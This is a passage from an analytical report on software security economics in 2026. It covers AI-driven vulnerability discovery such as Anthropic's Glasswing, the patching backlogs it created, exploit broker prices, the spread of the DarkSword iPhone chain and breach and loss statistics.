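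An earlier forecast gives a rough idea of how much these other causes matter. In February, when the backlogs and the growing number of issuers were already familiar, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, predicted 59,427 entries for 2026. In June it raised the figure to about 66,000. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, reports that the forecasters attribute the increase to changes in how people find and report flaws, not to worse software. By mid-November, with seven weeks to go, the count was about 40,000 above the February prediction. Computer Weekly quotes one of the forecasters, Éireann Leverett, as giving a 10 percent chance in February that the total would exceed 118,000, which it will if the autumn's pace continues.

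AI searches probably account for most of that excess. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that they were responsible for most new entries. VulnCheck could trace only 442 entries to Anthropic by 9 November, or 0.5 percent of the year's total, so most of the AI-driven entries must come from the many other people and companies that now search code with AI.

The new entries are also less severe on average. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) found that the share rated critical had roughly halved as the total rose. If the total doubles while that share halves, the number of critical flaws stays the same. The share of flaws that attackers use has not risen, but a steady share of a larger total means attackers are using more flaws.

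### Where repair falls behind

Flaws have become easy to find, but people still have to check each finding and fix the code. Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source part of Glasswing, which show how few findings have been both checked and fixed. The May figures below come from VulnCheck and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the November figures come from Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*.

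| | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | about 1,500 | about 4,500 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number waiting for one tripled. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results "a staggering failure". VulnCheck sells vulnerability data itself. It also used a lower figure of 217 fixes, which Cornelißen shows leaves out many projects that fixed a flaw without updating Anthropic. The totals also exclude flaws that Microsoft, Apple and the other partners quietly fixed in their own products. Even so, nearly 38,000 candidates produced 442 CVE entries, or about one for every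 86.

Most candidates are still awaiting the first step, a review by outside experts that Anthropic normally requires before a finding goes to a maintainer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the experts had reviewed 5,008 findings by 26 August and 6,376 by 2 November, or about 20 a day. At that pace, reviewing the other 31,590 would take more than four years.

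It is unclear how many of those are real. The reviewers accepted 94.2 percent of the findings they checked, but they started with those that looked most serious, so a smaller share of the rest may be valid. Anthropic also counts as valid any duplicates and any flaws that a maintainer declines to fix. Between August and November, the number of valid findings rose by 1,433, although the reviewers had checked only 1,368 more, so Anthropic must have changed its verdict on some earlier findings. This lends some support to VulnCheck's suspicion of the rising success rate.

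Maintainers have been harder to convince than reviewers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, spent hours in May on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos. Only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Of 34 later reports about curl that have become public, the project rejected 19, rated six as low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine. Maintainers have also agreed less with the model's severity ratings. Anthropic's contractors gave the same rating as the model in 89 percent of 198 early reports. But in a later analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude had rated 91.5 percent of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent.

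Even accurate reports create work for volunteers. Since 26 October, the curl project has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, where more people can help assess and fix them. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains Linux's networking code, estimated that a third to a half of the 648 patches in one batch were minor AI-driven fixes and clean-ups, and wrote that the maintainers were "completely overwhelmed". NIST, the US agency whose database adds severity ratings and other details to CVE entries, reclassified about 29,000 waiting entries as "Not Scheduled", according to *The receipts are in*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber.

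Users of software also have to do part of the repair. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. In the week before 18 November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency. Hendrix and Faler cite press reports suggesting that hurried patches were breaking systems, but the link to the outages is plausible rather than proven. The bank's spending on contractors fits Schneier's argument about externalities, because it is a cost of insecure software that falls largely on the customer.

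Repair goes much faster when the finder owns the system. By 30 November Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), compared with the 629 patched flaws in other people's open-source code. The numbers are not directly comparable, because an "issue" may be as small as a wrong setting. But the theory of externalities predicts a gap this wide, since Anthropic benefits from the internal repairs it pays for, while strangers benefit when a volunteer fixes a library.

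Delay has also become more dangerous, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to turn up in another model's search. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as the reason for giving maintainers less time before Anthropic publishes a flaw. From January 2027 they will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90. The probability of rediscovery, *p* in Rescorla's inequality, has risen, so keeping a flaw secret protects users for less time and the case for publishing is stronger. The shorter deadlines also put more pressure on maintainers who are already behind. Some serious flaws had passed even the old 90-day deadline without a public report, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days.

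### Evidence of neglect, or the end of the backlog?

These results can be read as evidence that the market was slow to remove latent flaws. Firefox and the Linux kernel were among the most closely examined programs in the world, and some of the richest companies in history depended on Linux. Yet after decades of market incentives, each program still had hundreds of serious flaws. If the market had been removing them at a good pace, a better detector would have found few.

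However, Dourado would ask anyone alleging a market failure to show that companies neglected a cheap remedy, and a large stock of flaws doesn't show that. An AI search of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in 2026, but no such search was available in 2015. Companies could instead have hired experts to find such flaws by reading code, but Mozilla describes that work as slow and the skills as scarce. The charge of neglect is stronger for memory errors, since memory-safe languages had existed for decades. Even there, Mozilla says it could not stop everything to rewrite its old C++ code.

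The more hopeful reading is that these searches were a market correction in the broad sense, though for some flaws it came after 27 years. Companies spent enormous sums developing AI models to sell, and within months of the breakthrough they were scanning code that nobody had paid to examine properly before.

The correction was largely accidental. Carlini and colleagues say that they did not train Mythos to find vulnerabilities, and that the ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Its development was funded by demand for AI that writes programs and does other work, and had little to do with demand for secure software. The example therefore supports the view that technical progress sometimes fixes an industry's old mistakes. It is much weaker evidence that insecurity itself creates the incentive to fix it. The same model also helps attackers,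 and Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage only in the long run, after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

Mozilla has made the boldest case for optimism, and ends its post with the claim that "the defects are finite". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Programmers build a browser from separate parts so that people can reason about whether it works correctly. It is complex, but not arbitrarily so.
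2. Its flaws should therefore be ones that a person could understand. Mozilla has seen none from Mythos that an elite human researcher could not have found.
3. Mozilla has also found no type of flaw, at any level of complexity, that humans can find and Mythos can't.
4. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expert effort on finding one flaw that the defenders' tools had missed. If machines find everything that experts can, that advantage disappears.
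5. Defenders can therefore find all of the flaws and fix them.

The weak point is the inference to the last step. A model that can find every type of flaw may still miss many individual flaws of each type. Opus 4.6 had presumably missed most of the 271 flaws that Mythos found, and OpenAI states in a heading that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. A finite number of flaws can also be very large, and attackers need only a few. Mozilla itself warns in a footnote that if AI writes so much code that people no longer understand it, new flaws may appear at least as fast as old ones disappear.

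However, curl's experience gives some support to Mozilla's view. A model that found hundreds of flaws in Firefox found one minor flaw in its first search of curl, a much smaller program. Some careful projects may already have few serious flaws left.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, offered another hopeful sign on 8 November. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports that developers of BPF, one part of the kernel, were now fixing bugs faster than new reports came in. Torvalds said that most other areas had not reached that point and that the tide "may" be starting to turn, which was more cautious than The Register's headline that he saw signs the flood had peaked. Fixing bugs faster than reports arrive reduces the backlog of known bugs but does not show how many are still unknown. The flood had not visibly ended elsewhere either.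 In mid-November, CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, a bulletin from the operator of the Czech academic network, listed 204 fixes for Chrome and 318 for the products of one business software company, Atlassian.

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders if they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. Mozilla can, but the maker of an old router may be unable to write patches or deliver them.

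### What would decide between them

The number of new CVE entries can't show whether latent flaws are running out. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that a dip in entries often means people were on holiday or ill. A better test would be to run the same model on the same program every few months, with the same budget, after developers have fixed what it found before. If it finds fewer flaws and each one costs more to find, that model is running out of flaws it can detect. The next step would be to run a new, stronger model on the same code. If it finds another 271 flaws, the earlier decline reflected only the old model's limits.

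Duplicate reports are also useful, although maintainers hate them. Suppose one search finds *n*<sub>1</sub> flaws, an independent search finds *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* of them are the same. Biologists who count fish by catching, marking and recatching them would estimate the total as

*N* ≈ *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>/*m*.

The less two large searches overlap, the more flaws this suggests are left to find. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws OpenAI found. Taken at face value, this means that everyone else had found about a third of all flaws of that kind. The true share could be lower, since similar models tend to find the same easy flaws, or higher, since some finders keep quiet.

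The overlap seems to be growing. According to VulnCheck, duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in early November, over a fifth of the entries. That fits a shrinking stock of latent flaws, but as VulnCheck notes, duplicates also accumulate when reported flaws go unrepaired long enough for someone else to find them.

To judge the market's role, researchers would need to know when each flaw entered the code. If the flaws found in 2027 and 2028 are mostly new, developers are fixing old flaws but still introducing others, and the incentives that produced the old ones have not changed much. If flaws become rare in both old and new code, AI tools are probably catching mistakes before release, as Carlini and colleagues expect. Researchers would also need to know how many machines run the repaired versions. Web server logs contain this information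 for browsers, but hardly anyone collects it for routers, factory equipment and banks' internal systems.

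## Exploit prices as a measure of security

Exploit prices are a rough measure of how much work it takes to exploit a flaw, which counts of flaws leave out. If a phone becomes harder to break into, fewer people can do it and each exploit takes them longer, so they should charge more. The highest advertised price for an iPhone exploit rose from $500,000 in 2015 to several million in 2024. CXOToday's *Zero-day Exploits Get Costlier* attributes such increases to companies making their products harder to hack. This is probably part of the reason, but prices also depend on who is buying, how many people are selling and how long an exploit keeps working.

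### Who buys exploits

The final customers are mostly governments, which use exploits for espionage and police work. Some buy from specialist companies such as Trenchant, which belongs to the US defence contractor L3Harris and sells only to the US government and its allies. Others buy finished spyware, such as NSO Group's Pegasus. Brokers buy exploits from independent researchers and resell them to governments and spyware makers without telling the company whose software is at risk.

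A software company may buy reports of flaws in its own products through a bug bounty. Apple (2025) reports paying more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000 each, although its top reward at the time was $1 million.

### Advertised prices from 2015 to 2026

The highest prices are for zero-click chains, which take over a phone without any action by its owner. One-click chains, which need the owner to open a link, are usually cheaper.

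| Date | Buyer | Target | Advertised maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium, a broker | iPhone, full remote takeover | $500,000 |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone, zero-click | $2m, up from $1.5m |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone, one-click | $1m, down from $1.5m |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android, zero-click | $2.5m |
| 2019 | Crowdfense, a broker | iPhone or Android, full chain | $3m |
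| September 2023 | Operation Zero, a Russian broker | iPhone or Android, full chain | $20m |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $5m to $7m |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Android | $5m |
| November 2025 | Apple's bounty | iPhone, zero-click | $2m, up from $1m |
| 2026 | Google's bounty | Pixel phone, zero-click | $1.5m, up from $1m |

The 2015 figure comes from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI agents compiled from press reports, leaks and court records. It is a useful guide but contains errors. The January 2019 prices come from Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*, and the 2024 prices come from SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*.

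Zerodium's top iPhone price quadrupled in a little over three years, or about 55 percent a year. Crowdfense's rose from $3 million to between $5 million and $7 million in five years, or 11 to 18 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. Operation Zero's $20 million offer does not fit well with these prices. SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* describes it as an increase from $200,000, but a US prosecutor later described the two figures as the ends of a range. Operation Zero's chief executive suggested that rivals were paying more than their outdated public price lists showed. He had reduced his own figure to $2.5 million by August 2025, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*.

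Software makers' bounties have been catching up with brokers' prices. In 2019 Google paid up to $200,000 for critical flaws, according to CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), while Zerodium offered more than 12 times as much for an Android exploit chain. Google's 2026 maximum of $1.5 million is a little under a third of what Crowdfense offered in 2024. This is market correction in the broad sense, since the companies chose to spend more to learn about their own flaws.

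### When supply changes

iPhone exploits became cheaper in 2019 because so many were for sale. Chaouki Bekrar, Zerodium's founder, said in Vice's *Exploit Sellers Say There are More iPhone Hacks on the Market* that iPhone exploits had flooded the market and that the firm was starting to refuse some. In 2020 it stopped buying several types for two to three months. Prices for zero-click chains did not change, since only a few became available each year.

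Bekrar argued that a surplus of exploits means a product is becoming less secure. This may be partly true, but Zerodium was also a buyer with an interest in low prices. SecurityWeek's *Increased Focus on iOS Hacking Leads to Drop in Exploit Prices* gives other reasons for the surplus. High prices had attracted more researchers to the iPhone, and public tools for removing Apple's restrictions had made the phone easier to study. Zuk Avraham, who founded two security firms, added that people expected Apple's next processor to include a new defence against memory errors, so researchers were selling exploits while they still had value. If Avraham was right, prices fell partly because iPhones were about to become more secure.

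Android's record price in 2019 also has several explanations. Bekrar credited better security. Andrea Zapparoli Manzoni, Crowdfense's director, told Vice that Android phones run so many versions that an exploit chain that works on all of them is almost impossible to find. He also said that more VIPs had begun to use Android. CERT-EU mentioned the release of Android 10, which perhaps nobody had broken into yet. The variety of versions makes a universal exploit harder to build, but it also delays patches, so it may not make any particular phone safer.

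### When demand changes

Experts quoted in Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Awards Climb as Software Security Improves* disagreed about what was raising prices. Brian Gorenc, who ran a large programme for buying vulnerabilities, pointed to governments and other wealthy organisations that wanted exploits for their own use. Dmitri Alperovitch thought the main reason was that so few working exploits existed. Demand was growing. Operation Zero attributed its $20 million offer to "high demand on the market", and NSO Group's annual revenue rose from about $40 million in 2013 to $243 million in 2020, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*.

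Demand alone can double the price of an exploit. Suppose a researcher spends $1 million building an iPhone exploit chain. One government would pay up to $5 million for exclusive use of it, but nobody else is bidding, so it offers $2 million and the researcher accepts. A year later, a second government enters the market, willing to pay up to $4 million. The researcher builds a similar chain at the same cost, and the first government now has to bid just over $4 million to get it. The price has doubled, but the phone is no harder to break into.

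Real offers can differ even more. In 2007, according to the same compilation, one government agency offered the researcher Charlie Miller $10,000 for a Linux exploit. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually dropped that condition and paid $50,000.

If prices stay far above the cost of building exploits, more researchers should enter the market and bring prices down, as seems to have happened with iPhones in 2019. A rise that lasts a decade is therefore better evidence that exploits are getting harder to build than a jump in a single year. The long rise in iPhone prices is fairly good evidence that iPhones became harder to attack, but it does not show how much harder, because the small number of people with the necessary skills and growing demand can also keep prices high for years.

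### One word for several products

Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, argues that much of the confusion about prices comes from lumping together a defect, a basic capability built from it, a complete exploit chain and lasting access to a device, which all have different prices. For example, a headline could report either of two offers Zerodium made in 2020 as the price of an iPhone exploit: up to $200,000 for taking over Apple's Safari browser without escaping its sandbox, or up to $2 million for a zero-click chain that survived a restart.

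Comparing an old price for a single flaw with a new price for a chain therefore exaggerates how much the price of each flaw has risen. The comparison is still fair for the total an attacker must pay to take over the phone, if both purchases achieve the same result. If the newer chain also has to work without a click and survive a restart, some of the higher price is for those features.

Public price lists also cover mainly phones, browsers and messaging apps, which governments want to break into because they hold people's private information. There is much less evidence for routers and most business software. Hacking contests include some neglected products, and SecurityWeek reports that Pwn2Own Ireland 2026 paid out $1.2 million for exploits against targets that included phones, printers and smart speakers. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* found that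 users of criminal forums typically offered $2,000 for N-day exploits and more than $10,000 for zero-days, and that almost half of the requests were for Microsoft products. Kaspersky's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* gives a much higher average price of $100,000 for exploits that let an attacker run code remotely, but warns that scams are common. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* includes one listing with an asking price of about $1,000 for a zero-day in an internet-connected device.

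An iPhone exploit chain can thus cost thousands of times as much as a way into a cheap device. Part of this gap reflects demand, since few spies want access to a doorbell. But the gap is so large that iPhone exploit prices don't show how secure software is in general.

### Advertised prices and actual sales

A price list gives the most a buyer might pay for an ideal exploit, and buyers and sellers usually keep the real price secret. The best-documented exception is Peter Williams, who became Trenchant's general manager while stealing its exploits and selling them to a Russian broker, which the US Treasury later identified as Operation Zero. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (February 2026) states that Williams sold at least eight exploit components under contracts worth up to $4 million and received $1.3 million. That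 is at most $500,000 promised and about $160,000 paid per component.

*Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), from journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter Zero Day, describes the Statement of Offense, the court document setting out the facts of the case. Williams agreed to prices of about $240,000 for one exploit in 2022, $2 million for another in December 2023 and $500,000 for another in June 2025.

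*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* calculates that Operation Zero's $20 million offer was 124 times the average payment. The comparison is misleading because the offer was for a complete chain against a phone, whereas Williams sold components, and the court papers do not identify the products those components targeted. He also signed at least one contract before the offer appeared. The Statement of Offense describes the $2 million contract as consistent with a bounty the broker had advertised that September. But if the advertised range ran from $200,000 to $20 million, almost any substantial price would have been consistent with it.

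Leaked records from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, allow a closer comparison because they include both asking and final prices. According to the compilation, the company bought an Adobe Reader exploit listed at $100,000 for $80,500, or 81 percent of the asking price, and a Windows exploit initially priced at $150,000 for $95,000, or 63 percent. Both sales took place around 2014 and involved desktop software, so they may not be typical of phone exploit sales today.

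Williams's prices are also a poor measure of what exploits cost to develop, because he stole the tools and paid nothing to make them. He told the FBI that the loss of just two of them had cost Trenchant about $35 million. Zero Day reports that prosecutors asked for that amount in restitution, but the judge ordered $10 million on top of the $1.3 million Williams had already agreed to pay. A legitimate seller can sell the same tool to several allied governments, so the price in one contract may greatly understate what the tool is worth.

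### What a month of access costs

Buyers care how long an exploit will keep working. Operation Zero promised Williams an initial payment and more if the code kept working. The June 2025 contract was for $500,000, with $200,000 of it due in later payments. Another contract included at least three months of technical support at $10,000 a month.

An exploit's price divided by how long it works is a better measure of security than the price alone. Suppose an exploit costs $2 million and works for 24 months before the vendor fixes the flaw. Access then costs about $83,000 a month. If a later exploit costs $4 million and works for only six months, access costs about $667,000 a month, which is eight times as much even though the price only doubled.

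| Price | How long the exploit works | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| $2m | 24 months | $83,000 |
| $4m | 6 months | $667,000 |
| $4m | 48 months | $83,000 |
| $500,000 | 6 months | $83,000 |

Better security can even lower the price of an exploit. If a buyer will pay at most $83,000 for each month an exploit works, and the vendor starts fixing flaws within six months, the buyer will offer only about $500,000. Researchers who need $1 million to build an exploit will then stop making them, and exploits for that product will have no market price.

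Exploit chains tend to fail sooner than single exploits because fixing any one flaw can break the whole chain. If six flaws each have the 6.9-year average lifespan from RAND's study of privately held zero-days, and their chances of discovery are constant and independent, the first will be discovered after about 14 months on average. The attacker may be able to replace the broken part, but that costs more.

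Price lists do not show how long exploits last, so outsiders cannot calculate a reliable monthly cost for real phones. Even that measure would not separate better security from higher demand, because a bidding war raises the monthly cost too.

### What AI discovery did to prices in 2026

AI affects both the cost of finding flaws and how long exploits remain useful. Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026) reports that a model turned a known Linux flaw into a working exploit in less than a day for under $2,000. It predicts that automated services will take over routine discovery and that the market will split in two. OpenAI's search in October supports the first prediction, since it cost about $1,280 for each Linux flaw that gave complete control of a computer. Hacking Team paid $95,000 for a Windows exploit with a similar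 effect. The first figure is a cost and the second is a price, but this part of an exploit chain has probably become much cheaper to produce.

Google soon changed its bounties along these lines. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* reports that the new top reward is for a zero-click chain that takes over a Pixel's Titan M2 security chip and survives a restart. A chain that does not survive a restart earns at most $750,000. Google also reduced payments for Chrome flaws and prioritized types of Android flaw that AI tools have trouble finding, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) adds that Google still expected its total payments to exceed the record $17.1 million of 2025. Google now has a cheaper way to find Chrome flaws, so the lower rewards for them are not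 evidence that Chrome has become less secure.

In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that finding vulnerabilities is not becoming cheap in general, since brokers pay up to $9 million for a zero-click phone exploit chain and $3 million for Chrome and Safari exploits. Vlcek writes for AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding flaws. Crowdfense advertised nearly the same prices in 2024, including a $9 million maximum, according to SecurityWeek, so these prices are poor evidence of what happened after AI models became good at finding flaws in 2026.

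Future prices will be hard to interpret for the same reason. A fall could be bad for users if it happens because AI makes exploits easier to build. It could also be good for them if it happens because vendors find the same flaws within weeks and buyers will not pay much for such brief access. Ellis notes that AI is shortening the timescale for both sides.

### An expensive chain that spread

High prices are supposed to protect ordinary people by limiting the most powerful exploits to a few rich buyers with specific targets. Apple wrote in 2025 that the only attacks it saw on the core of iOS cost millions of dollars to develop and affected very few people. DarkSword, an iPhone exploit chain that several groups used from November 2025, shows how that protection can fail.

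Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) explains that the chain used six vulnerabilities to take over iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) judges that a government probably designed it. Google observed these users:

- An unidentified group targeted people in Saudi Arabia through a website that imitated Snapchat.
- PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, was linked to attacks in Turkey in November and to another customer's attacks in Malaysia in January 2026.
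- A suspected Russian espionage group put the chain on Ukrainian websites from December 2025 or earlier, so that visiting a site could infect a phone.

The group in Saudi Arabia made basic mistakes. Its code sent some phones an exploit for the wrong version of iOS and at first ignored a version that had been out for two months. Google suspects someone wrote that code months before the group acquired or used it. The group therefore probably got the chain from someone more skilled.

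Google does not report what any of these users paid. The original buyer may well have paid millions, but an exploit, like any software, costs almost nothing to copy. A $6 million chain costs $600,000 per target if it is used against ten people, but only $600 per phone if several groups share it and infect 10,000 phones.

Exploits can spread through resale. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that, according to US officials, Operation Zero resold some of Williams's tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams also discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians. An earlier set of iPhone exploits, Coruna, had also spread among several groups, including the suspected Russian group that later used DarkSword.

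Google reported the DarkSword flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed all six by iOS 26.3. The suspected Russian group was still using the chain in March 2026, presumably against people who had not installed the updates.

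## Breaches and exploited flaws: the record of harm

Exploit prices show what an attack costs the attacker, but users care about how often attacks succeed and how much they lose. If products became safer over the past 25 years, harm should have fallen too, at least relative to how much people do online. None of the available measures, which are counts of exploited flaws, breach investigations and reports of financial losses, shows a clear decline.

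### How many flaws attackers use

*Look What You Made Us Patch*, a Google report by Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), counts 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 for about five years, above its level before 2021. In 2025, 43 of the zero-days, or 48 percent, were in products for businesses, the highest share so far. These included 21 in security and networking products, such as firewalls and the VPN gateways employees use to connect from home. Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the year's total.

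Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) gives a broader count that includes N-days. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, an article on the news site The Record, that 141 vulnerabilities were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 210, an increase of two-thirds. Google attributes the rise to N-days and saw no flood of new zero-days. It thinks attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch, which reveals the flaw the patch fixes.

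VulnCheck's numbers are much larger. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the company found the first evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025. Attackers had used 29 percent of them on or before the day their CVE entry appeared, up from 24 percent in 2024. Some of these were not zero-days, because vendors had announced them publicly before anyone gave them a CVE number, as Garrity explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*.

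| Source of the count | What it includes | Total for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Charrier and colleagues | Flaws that attackers used before a patch was public | 90 |
| Google's broader count, from Greig | Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period | 127 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, from Garrity | Additions to the agency's list of exploited flaws, mostly serious ones in products that federal agencies use | 245 |
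| VulnCheck, from Garrity | Flaws of any age whose first known exploitation came to light that year | 884 |

The organisations' totals differ almost tenfold, so comparing one's figure with another's from a later year makes no sense. VulnCheck's total of 884 was 15 percent higher than in 2024, but some of the increase may come from closer monitoring, because during 2025 the company added a large new source of reports and began logging attacks on its own decoy machines.

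The series also disagree about 2026. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counts 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, only 10 percent more than in the previous six months, although the number of new CVE entries grew by 45 percent. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found about 40 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the second quarter, roughly the same as before, while the number of serious flaws disclosed doubled. Google's steeper rise may partly reflect its inclusion of July and August, when disclosures peaked, since the other two counts leave those months out. For now, there is better evidence that exploitation has not fallen than that it has increased sharply.

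### The small share that attackers exploit

Attackers ignore most flaws. VulnCheck (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 they had exploited 1 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed that year. The share they eventually exploit must be higher, because more than half of the 884 exploited flaws in the report had CVE numbers from earlier years.

Another way to express the rate is to divide the number of flaws newly exploited in a period by the number newly disclosed. By Garrity's figures, this ratio peaked at 2.7 percent in late 2023 and fell to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. The number of exploited flaws rose, but the ratio fell because AI searches and other changes had swelled the number of disclosures. The ratio helps someone decide which patches to install first, but it does not show how safe users are.

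Flaws found with AI have so far been about as likely to be exploited as others. Garrity identified 1,061 of them, and attackers had exploited 14 (1.3 percent). With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.2 percent. Attackers had exploited one of the 126 CVE entries that Garrity traced to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, compared with about two expected at the average rate.

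Garrity concludes that the danger of AI discovery has been overhyped relative to the evidence. That may be premature. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that none of the major AI search programmes ran for the full six months, since Glasswing began in April and its rivals at Microsoft and OpenAI in May. Exploitation often comes to light months after disclosure, but it can also happen quickly. After a flaw that an AI agent found in BeyondTrust's software was disclosed, Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days and five more groups within seven, according to Greig.

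### How breaches begin

Attackers can also get into a company without exploiting any software flaw, by using a stolen password or deceiving an employee. Better code would not stop these attacks, so only breaches that start with an exploited vulnerability are evidence about whether markets corrected software's latent flaws.

The best-known source on breaches is an annual study by the telecommunications company Verizon. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from the year ending in autumn 2025. Almost a hundred organisations contributed data, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate attacks.

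| How the attackers first got in | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 31% |
| Phishing (deceptive messages) | 16% |
| Using stolen passwords or other credentials | 13% |
| Pretexting (winning someone's trust with an invented story) | 6% |

The 31 percent leaves out breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misconduct. Including them lowers the share that began with a vulnerability to about 28 percent.

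That share has risen quickly. It was 14 percent in the 2024 edition, according to Telecompetitor's *Verizon Data Breach Report*. SecurityWeek reports that exploitation rose another 34 percent in the next edition, which brings the share to about a fifth. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that exploitation overtook stolen credentials in 2026 for the first time in the study's 19 years. The data predate the newest AI models, so AI searches for flaws like those of 2026 cannot explain the rise.

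The share of breaches that begin with a vulnerability can rise even if attackers don't exploit more flaws. Suppose 200 of 1,000 breaches begin with a vulnerability. If better logins and training prevent half of the other 800, the share rises from 20 to 33 percent with no additional exploits. The absolute numbers don't settle the matter either. Verizon's sample grew from 12,195 breaches to more than 22,000 in a year, and CPO Magazine's *2025 Verizon DBIR* (2025) reports that the researchers thought part of the previous year's increase might reflect more reporting. A single flaw can also affect the figures a great deal. A vulnerability in the file-transfer program MOVEit let attackers into many organisations at once and was one of the main reasons for the jump in the 2024 edition.

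Slow patching is a better-documented cause. The organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed 26 percent of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. The typical organisation had 50 percent more of these critical flaws to patch than the year before. Roughly, an organisation that fixed 38 of 100 flaws one year and 26 percent of 150 the next would have fixed about the same number, 39, but left 111 unfixed instead of 62.

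Many of these breaches therefore happened after the vendor had supplied a fix. A customer who takes six weeks to install a patch is exposed for those six weeks, so the correction lag includes them, even if a defender of the market could reasonably say the seller had done its part.

### Where the money goes

Victims of internet crime reported losses of $20.9 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That was 26 percent more than in 2024 and about 20 times as much as in 2015. At first sight, these figures appear to be strong evidence against the view that security improved.

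However, most of the money was lost in ways that have little to do with software flaws. Fraud accounted for 85 percent of the total. The largest item was $8.6 billion in investment scams, which don't depend on software vulnerabilities because victims typically send their own money to a fake trading site.

The FBI groups five types of crime as cyber threats, and these are the most likely to involve technical attacks:

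| Type of crime | Reported losses in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Data breaches at organisations | $435m |
| Ransomware, which blocks access to data until the victim pays | $32m |
| Other malicious software | $19m |
| SIM swapping, in which a criminal takes over a phone number | $17m |
| Botnets, which are networks of infected computers | $14m |

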